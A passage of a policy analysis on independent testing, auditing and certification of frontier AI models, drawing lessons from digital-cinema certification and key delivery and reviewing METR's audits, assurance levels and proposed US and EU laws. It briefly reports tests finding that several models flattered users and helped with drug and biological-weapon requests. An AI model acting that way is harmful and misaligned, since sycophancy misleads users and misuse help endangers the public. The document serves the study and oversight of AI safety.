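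In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should reduce any need for fees from developers. It does accept free use of their models, and its dependence on them for access might tempt it to soften its criticism. Its record so far is reassuring. In May METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

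In 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, which tests AI models. The key gave access only to models that were already public, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A laboratory holding several developers' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

Private auditors could add capacity fairly quickly, but developers could choose among them, which again raises the risk that they pick a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop developers from shopping around, and waiting periods before auditors take jobs at companies they have audited. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea as well as practical experience of it.

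| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Access to government expertise | May lack staff and computing |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experience with dangerous tests | Needs foreign developers' consent |
| METR | No fees from the companies it assessed | Depends on developers for access |
| Private auditors | Could expand quickly | May compete by being lenient |
| Rival developers | Know how to get the most from a model | Gain or lose from the result |

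### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

Rival AI developers have tested each other's models on a substantial scale once. In June and July 2025, Anthropic ran its own behavioural tests on four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models for the tests, and both published their findings in August.

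Anthropic mostly used simulated situations. For instance, it might give a model the role of an office assistant and an opportunity to harm its employer or help a criminal. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse more readily than Anthropic expected, including with requests about drugs and biological weapons. Most of the models from both companies were too quick to flatter users.

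OpenAI tested whether Claude models followed a developer's instructions over a user's, resisted tricks and avoided inventing facts. They handled conflicting instructions well but resisted some tricks less well than OpenAI's o3. On factual questions, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which led to fewer false statements but made them less helpful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and got more wrong.

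The exercise gives some support for having rivals test each other's models. Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3, so its finding is more believable than the same praise from OpenAI would be. Each company also used tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. But the results can't be used to rank the models, because the two companies used different tests and each knew its own models better. Anthropic acknowledged it was not attempting an exact comparison.

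Testing between rivals would also be harder to repeat before a release, because a company that tests an unreleased model learns what its rival is about to sell. Two companies that test each other every few months might also both become more lenient for fear of retaliation. In a larger group, the body could assign testers at random and have a neutral laboratory repeat some of the tests.

### Four levels of assurance

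An auditor who spent three weeks asking a model questions and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such reports apart. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online connection, and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
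| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some of the model's internal workings, testing records, safety documents and staff | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model and any decision they choose | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus the computing hardware, with surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they cannot test. They could report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. They would probably miss a skill that takes great effort to bring out, and they could not detect deliberate concealment.

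At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests and check whether staff followed the release procedure. This should expose carelessness, or a company that published only its best results, but it would not expose a secret training run.

AAL-3 closes most of those gaps. Auditors would follow major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company would have to fund their work. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the developer will cheat if it can, such as a government verifying another country's promises. The authors considered AAL-4 infeasible in January 2026 and AAL-3 at least very difficult. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

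A laboratory testing a projector has more access than an AAL-1 auditor because it has the whole machine and can run it without the manufacturer watching. An AI auditor often sends questions to the developer's computers and must trust that the developer has connected the right model. Secure computing environments can protect both sides by hiding the tests from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried one such system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

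The levels measure how closely an auditor has examined a company, so a company could undergo a thorough AAL-3 audit and get terrible results. A certificate should therefore state the level and the result separately. Otherwise customers may mistake "AAL-3" for a safety grade.

### Evidence that rivals must not see

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models now that AI did part of the research. It was one of the most detailed outside assessments of an AI company so far. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. The assessment came closest to AAL-2 in length and access, though it addressed a single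 question.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. One set of test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This motive is reasonable on both commercial and safety grounds, since publishing a faster way to train models would help Anthropic's competitors and speed up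 the race that worries METR.

Under terms METR had negotiated, Anthropic could remove anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where material is missing, but have to trust METR about what it contains.

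A related review shows what an outsider with full access can add. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

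"Less than 2" was a fair description of Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close to 2 the estimate was and how uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers who saw only the public version could not easily have reached that view.

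Secrecy has not always been such a problem. METR (2025) found an earlier set of Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. A pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 examined the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. Evidence about the speed of research is unusually valuable to competitors, much more so than the number of break-in tasks a model solves. A joint body could therefore publish most of its test results in full and still have trouble with audits of the companies themselves.

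That trouble would be worse if SAFA's own staff did the audits. Anthropic would have to show the staff material that it had removed from a public report to keep it from other developers, two of which would be helping pay the staff's salaries. Outside auditors would be a better choice. Each auditor could assign separate teams to competing companies and bar anyone who had seen one company's research methods from auditing another for a year or two. A government agency or a second auditor could read the full report and confirm that the public version was a fair summary.

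### Thirty days to test a model

Hassabis proposed 30 days for reviewing a model before release. That would have been too short for DCI's tests, which took six to eight weeks, let alone for security validation.

Projector makers could accept the wait because a design might sell for years. If a projector stays on sale for five years, seven weeks of testing equals less than 3% of that time. By contrast, OpenAI's flagships GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out roughly two months apart, so a 30-day review would equal about half that interval.

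Even so, developers can work on the next model while a laboratory tests the current one, so reviews need not halve the number of releases. Each model would reach customers up to a month later, but the interval between models could stay the same. The delay still puts a company at a disadvantage if its rival does not wait, which is one reason to make the review period the same for everyone.

A fixed test would easily fit in the time available. Under the draft clause for the break-in test, preparation takes ten working days. The 400 attempts take at most 3,200 hours in total, so a laboratory running 50 at a time would finish them in under three days. That would leave about two weeks to repeat the test with tools adapted to the model and to investigate anything odd.

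An audit of the company would not fit in the 30 days. METR's work at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and even an AAL-1 audit can take a few months. Brundage and colleagues suggest scheduling the audit of each part according to how fast it changes. Auditors would study a company's management and security periodically, review each new model when it appears, and use software to watch for changes to filters and tools. By the time a developer submitted a model, the auditors would already know the company and could spend the 30 days on what was new.

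If five developers each released six significant models a year, the laboratories would have to test 30 a year, or two or three at any one time. At the estimated price of AAL-1, that would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. The developers could easily afford it, but finding enough qualified people would be harder, because the work would take more testers than exist today.

A review before release also comes too late for some dangers. METR pointed out in January 2025 that a model can do harm while only the developer's staff are using it, or if someone steals it. For the most capable models, the 30 days should probably begin before the developer lets its own agents use the model widely. Developers will resist this because they increasingly rely on their newest models to build the next ones.

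### Wording a certificate

The longest review still covers only some skills, on certain dates, with the access the developer allowed. A certificate for the model in the earlier examples could truthfully read as follows:

> The laboratory tested this model, identified by the fingerprint of its weights, between 1 and 26 March 2027. It used release 1.0 of the shared break-in test and a version of the model that does not refuse the tasks. The model solved 56 of 400 tasks with the shared tools and 60 of 400 with tools adapted to it. Both results are within the limit. The laboratory worked at AAL-1 and relied on the developer's description of how it trained the model. The certificate covers no other skill. It lapses if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools, and in any case on 26 September 2027.

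The certificate does not use the word "safe", because the laboratory has no evidence about most of the ways the model could cause harm. Even for breaking into computers, the laboratory has shown only that the model solved fewer tasks than a limit other people chose, which does not prove that the model is bad at it. If the developer withheld anything the laboratory asked for, the certificate should state that too. Auditors of company accounts already qualify their opinions when they cannot get the evidence they need.

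Developers will want a shorter statement for their advertisements, and "certified" could soon become as loose a term as "DCI compliant" was in 2006. The body could own the word as a trademark and license it only for use with the name of the test, the result and the expiry date. It would also need a public register where customers could check whether a model's certificate had lapsed. The laboratory could keep the register accurate by sampling the public version of the model every week and comparing it with the version it tested.

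## Giving a pass or a fail a consequence

A certificate matters only if someone is worse off without one. DCI could not fine a manufacturer or close a cinema, and its own members were free to ignore the specification. Manufacturers followed it anyway, mainly because the studios controlled the keys that unlock films. The studios also helped pay for compliant equipment.

### How a key unlocks a film

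Suppose a film opens on screen 5 of a cinema on Friday 5 March 2027. The studio encrypts the film once and sends every cinema the same scrambled files, which are useless without a set of content keys. Cinepedia's *The Trust Model* and SMPTE's *D-Cinema Operations — Key Delivery Message* (2023) explain how those keys reach the right machine:

1. The media block on screen 5 has a pair of linked keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the device, can open it. A digital certificate ties the public key to that device, and DCI recognises the certificate as a declaration that the device meets its specification.
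2. The distributor hires a company to make keys. That company takes the cinema and the dates from the booking, then finds the media block's certificate in its trusted device list (TDL), a database of approved equipment and its locations.
3. The company locks the content keys with the media block's public key and adds a start and an end time, perhaps from Thursday noon until two weeks later. It signs the result, called a key delivery message (KDM), and sends it to the cinema.
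4. The media block opens the KDM with its private key and plays the film between those times. It also keeps a security log, which the distributor can inspect later.

Each KDM has one recipient, so a film on 3,000 screens needs at least 3,000 of them. If the film does well, the distributor sends a KDM with later dates, and the cinema keeps the same files. If the media block breaks, even a replacement of the same make can't open the old KDM, because its private key is different. Cinemas have to report such changes because, according to Cinepedia's *Trusted Device List & Workflow*, an out-of-date device list may stop the film from playing.

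A device missing from the list gets no KDM and can't play an encrypted film. But none of these steps tests the device. The certificate is only a declaration, and according to Cinepedia, distributors often think it enough to trust the public keys manufacturers give them. A bad laboratory report therefore keeps a device from playing encrypted films only if somebody acts on it, by leaving the device off a list or refusing to make a key.

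### The cost of a dark screen

In 2010 nobody could blacklist a device everywhere. Karagosian (2010), in *Who Do You Trust?*, explained that many companies made KDMs, led by Deluxe and Technicolor, and that each kept its own private list. The industry also had no "revocation list" of devices that had lost their approval. Such lists come from electronic finance, where a customer whose payment machine is on the list can use another one. A cinema can't easily move an audience to another projector, so if a distributor cancels the key, the showing can't go ahead.

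Withholding a key from a cinema would lose the distributor money too. If a screen takes $6,000 in a week and the distributor keeps half, the cinema and the distributor would each lose $3,000. Threatening to withhold keys before the cinema has bought a projector costs the distributor almost nothing, because the cinema can choose another make and only the manufacturer loses a sale. The keys therefore gave the studios a great deal of power over what cinemas bought next, but much less over the equipment they already had. This probably helps to explain why first-generation projectors kept receiving films despite their doubtful security validation.

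Karagosian thought that revocation lists raised a valid concern about gatekeepers. In 2012 MovieLabs, the major studios' joint research company, was planning a single worldwide device list that might have eased this concern. The list would be voluntary, open to everyone on equal terms and available at cost. Its operator would not make any KDMs, so recording what equipment a cinema had would be separate from deciding whether to send it a film. The plan was at an early stage, and in 2019 Cinepedia still described several lists, many of them private.

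A register of AI certificates could use the same separation. The standards body would record which models had passed, and each customer or government would decide for itself what to do about the others. Separate decisions would also avoid a joint refusal to deal, which is risky under competition law.

The keys enforced compliance only where cinemas needed Hollywood's films. Many Indian cinemas earned most of their income from Indian films and could stay in business without Hollywood's digital releases, so they installed cheaper digital systems that did not meet DCI's specification.

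### Virtual print fees

The studios also offered a reward, the virtual print fee (VPF). A distributor paid this fee when its film opened on a newly equipped digital screen, using money it saved on prints. An intermediary such as AccessIT typically borrowed the money to buy the equipment and used the fees to repay the loan.

In 2001 a print cost at least $1,500, and a digital projector looked likely to cost at least $100,000. Suppose the distributor pays a $1,000 fee for each digital copy and another $200 to deliver it. It saves $300 per screen, or $900,000 on a release to 3,000 screens. If 15 films a year open on each screen, the intermediary collects $15,000 a year per projector and recovers its $100,000 in six years and eight months, before interest. The fee then ends, and the distributor saves $1,300 per screen. The fee, the delivery cost and the number of films are assumptions, but the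 example shows how both sides could gain.

These contracts did tie payment to compliance. As Digital Cinema Report explained, they required the equipment to meet DCI's specification. An intermediary that bought cheaper machines outside the specification would have risked losing $15,000 a year on each while still owing $100,000, and its bank would have had good reason to ask questions before lending. (The European Commission's objection was to a different term, the promise of the best price.)

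The earliest contracts can't have depended on a laboratory report, because intermediaries were installing equipment before DCI had published its test plan. Those contracts presumably relied on the manufacturer's assurances and a promise of later upgrades. Even so, they gave lenders and installers a financial interest in the specification without requiring DCI to certify anything.

### The temporary format that stayed

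Keys and fees did not get rid of Interop quickly. SMPTE had published many of its digital cinema standards by the end of 2007, but distributors were still sending Interop packages more than ten years later. Interop also supports encryption and KDMs, so a studio gave up little security by continuing to use it.

Suppose 10% of a film's 3,000 screens can play only Interop, and each screen earns the distributor $3,000 in the opening week. A distributor that sends only the SMPTE version loses $900,000. Adding an Interop version might cost a few thousand dollars, so the distributor prepares both. The cinemas have no reason to upgrade, since every film still arrives in a format they can play. A distributor that wanted to drop Interop had to persuade the last few hundred cinemas to upgrade first or accept the loss.

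An AI standards body's interim test could easily stay in use after its replacement is ready, as Interop did in digital cinema. If the body publishes an interim break-in test, laboratories will build their tools around it and developers will want to keep quoting their old scores. The body should therefore set an expiry date for the interim test when it publishes it.

### Who holds the keys to an AI model?

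AI already has something like a KDM. When a business pays for a closed model, the developer issues an access key that works only for that customer, and can cancel it at any time. But nobody issues similar keys to developers, so a company that trained and hosts its own model can keep selling it without anyone's permission, unless a law or contract prevents it.

Other organisations do control things that a developer needs. The table compares them, and the judgements about incentives are necessarily rough.

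| Who | What they control | Incentive to use it | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies | Rented computing | Weak, because developers are large customers | Change supplier or build data centres |
| Chip makers | Future deliveries | Weak, for the same reason | Use the chips it has |
| Business customers | Their own spending | Moderate | Sell to less careful customers |
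| Government buyers | Public contracts | Moderate | Give up the contracts or obtain a waiver |
| Insurers | Cover for accidents | Strong if they expect large claims | Go without cover |
| App stores | Apps on phones | Weak | Sell through the web |
| Regulators | Access to a national market | Strong after an accident | Release elsewhere or keep the model internal |

Cloud companies are technically the nearest match for the studios. A developer needs computing power every hour, much as a cinema needs new films every week, and a cloud company could cut off a model within minutes. But Google runs a large cloud business and also trains frontier models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. If these companies enforced the specification, they would be punishing themselves or their partners. If they agreed with one another to refuse a model, they would also face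 the antitrust problem of a joint boycott.

A chip maker loses most of its control when it delivers the chips. Researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless they regularly received a new digital licence, which would work much like a KDM. Whoever issued the licences could then require proof of testing. But this would not affect chips that developers already own, and it would give the issuer a great deal of power. A security flaw in the licensing system could also shut down computers that had nothing to do with frontier AI.

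A fairly small group of business customers, such as hospitals and banks, might be able to get a developer to run a safety test without organising every buyer. In the earlier example of two developers tempted to skip a test, a developer was $4 million better off skipping it when an accident would cost it $300 million. If skipping also lost it customers worth $5 million in profit, it would run the test. However, those customers would have to be willing to use a worse or more expensive model when the best one had no certificate, and some would surely make an exception.

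Government purchasing rules have already supported part of DCI's specification. American agencies must generally use validated products when they encrypt sensitive data, which gave manufacturers a reason to put equipment through FIPS testing and supported a network of specialist laboratories. DCI was then able to require the same validation for media blocks. An agency buying an AI model could similarly require a certificate, and private customers might do the same. But a defence department under pressure to get the most capable model might waive the requirement, and a developer might submit a special government version for testing and sell a different one to everyone else.

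Insurers could put less pressure on developers by refusing coverage, because a developer with billions in revenue can cover many losses itself. They would have more influence if a law made developers liable for damage their agents do, since the largest possible losses would then be worth insuring. App stores could remove a chatbot from most phones, but they have no control over models that businesses use over the internet. Google also owns one of the two main stores, so it would be judging its competitors' products as well as its own.

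Only a government can bind a company without its consent. For example, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models in June 2026.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Most of these methods assume that the developer keeps control of its model, which it gives up if it publishes the weights. A film key expires after two weeks, but a copy of the weights works indefinitely, like an unencrypted film package, which plays on any compatible equipment without a KDM. If a laboratory later finds that the model is very good at breaking into computers, withdrawing the certificate won't stop people from using the copies they already have.

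Open-weight models are not far behind. In December 2026 the best of them trailed the best public closed models by about three months.

If SAFA's members withhold a model because it fails the break-in test, and the gap stays at three months, an outsider may publish a similarly capable model about three months later. Companies could use the delay to fix security flaws, perhaps with help from the withheld model. The delay might also exceed three months, since some outsiders may learn from the public outputs of closed models, and withholding the model would give them less to learn from. But the delay would be temporary, and SAFA's members would lose sales to the outsider once it ended.

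Open weights have to be certified before publication. The laboratory should test the model without its filters and after some further training, because users can remove the filters and train the model themselves. After publication, governments and customers still have some influence over hosting. The largest open models need far more hardware than a home computer has, so many businesses pay a cloud company to run them. A law could require that company to check for a certificate, but it would do little to stop a criminal group or a foreign state from running an uncertified model on its own computers.

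### Reviews and auditors in Washington

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that President Trump had signed an executive order a few days earlier to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Agencies could adopt an industry specification for these reviews fairly easily, because a developer that helped write the test would have little reason to object to it. But a voluntary review does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model that does badly.

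In practice developers may have less choice. A new bill would require approval before release, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. After the export controls in June, it would be risky for a developer to ignore a serious objection from the government.

The September accord between the White House and six companies deals with auditing. Its formal name is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the title of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives a fair idea of its legal force. It originally had no dates. In December Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to a timetable with the White House task force, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model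 safety’*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a schedule for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards, which is a little odd, and no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The standards will also be internal, so six auditors could end up checking six companies against six different documents. A shared specification would be immediately useful, and the companies could adopt one without a new law. The accord also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had publicly opposed the White House's earlier plan for an AI standards body.

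### Three bills in Congress

Congress has three serious proposals for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who would do the testing and how much a company would have to prove.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
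|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet federal safety standards | Get approval before release | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal standards |
| Room for an industry specification | As a source for federal standards | As evidence for approval | As the verifiers' main test |

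The last row is an inference from the design of each bill. FRONTIER leaves the most room for a shared specification, because its independent verifiers would need a standard to measure against and the government would not supply a binding one. If SAFA had a specification ready, verifiers would probably use it, which would give three large companies considerable influence over a legal process. Under MONITOR, the regulator could accept a pass on the shared test as part of an application. Under SAFE, federal officials would choose the standards, so they could adopt a good industry test or reject a weak one.

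SAFE would go furthest. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it released them, which would cover the period when only the developer's own agents use the newest model. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. DCI never attempted anything comparable, since it had no reason to slow projector development.

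The sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that "No industry gets to police itself". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, puts more weight on clear rules and an outside check.

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies where practical. Government policy describes such bodies much as the 2004 antitrust amendment does, so SMPTE would qualify but a group of three developers like SAFA would not. An agency could still adopt SAFA's test, but it would have a weaker reason to prefer that test to one of its own. Federal rules that adopt an outside document also normally cite a particular edition, so SAFA could not weaken the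 rule by changing its test.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service, and SAFE is still a discussion draft. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version of FRONTIER in July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, so SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

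FRONTIER grew out of a June draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A revenue threshold spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But a company can give away a very capable model and earn little, so a capability threshold, such as the one Hassabis proposed, would cover dangerous open-weight models more reliably.

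### California and Europe already have laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and explain how they use national and international standards and industry best practices. The state can fine a developer that breaks its published framework.

SB 53 therefore offers the quickest way to give an industry specification some legal force, because it wouldn't require a new law. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote the shared break-in test into their frameworks, California's attorney general could take action against any of them that skipped it. A developer could still change its framework, but it would have to publish and justify the change.

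The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a developer gained $4 million by skipping the test, so a single fine would not deter it, although bad publicity might. SB 53 also gives the state no power to stop a release in an emergency, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The law may still influence rules elsewhere. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and in *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues expect California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to matter well beyond the state.

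The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, which is close to what SAFA hopes to write. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Until one exists, a developer can follow an approved code of practice or try to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission would not adopt an American industry document directly, but SAFA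 could offer its tests to the European organisations, much as DCI relied on SMPTE and ISO.

### The case for legal backing

A law would apply to companies that do not want to join. It would also help the two developers tempted to skip a safety test, because both would have to run it, and they would not need an agreement that might break antitrust law.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, made a broader request to Senate leaders, asking for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. METR's experience at Anthropic partly supports this, since Anthropic decided how much of the evidence readers could see. But METR got its access through a voluntary agreement, and it is unclear whether an inspector with legal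 powers would have learned as much from a less cooperative company.

The law could also help with dangers that buyers ignore, because a regulator can also consider harm to people the buyer doesn't serve. A hospital may insist on a certificate because a faulty model could harm its patients, but it has less reason to care whether the same model helps a stranger attack a power station.

### The case against

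The most practical objection is the delay. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other requirements would take effect only after 18 months. OpenAI's last two flagship models came out about two months apart. At that pace, nine more could appear before the main rules applied. A voluntary body could change its tests several times in the same period.

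Capacity is another problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's ability to carry it out. If developers submit 30 models a year and CAISI can test 20, the other ten must wait or be released untested. Private laboratories could help, but because there are only about five frontier developers to examine, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. This seems plausible if Congress funds the testing. Without more money, CAISI would probably have to rely on private testers.

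A weak law could also be worse than no law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim also worries that passing such a bill would use up Congress's interest. An industry specification could do similar damage if a law treated a pass as proof that the developer had been careful, because a company could then use an outdated certificate to defend itself in court. A law should let courts consider a certificate as evidence, but not as decisive.

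Finally, licensing gives officials a lot of power over a few very valuable companies. An administration could delay a model because it disliked the company's politics, or approve one because its owner was a supporter. Published tests would make this harder to hide, since everyone could see that a model had met the limit, but an official could still cite a risk that the tests didn't cover. Developers would need a quick right of appeal to a court, particularly if they could lose their lead during a delay of a few weeks.

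These objections are stronger against a slow or badly drafted law than against legal backing in general. SAFE's 18-month delay could even be useful, because developers could spend it writing the shared tests and trying them on new models. CAISI would then have a year of results to examine before deciding which tests to adopt.
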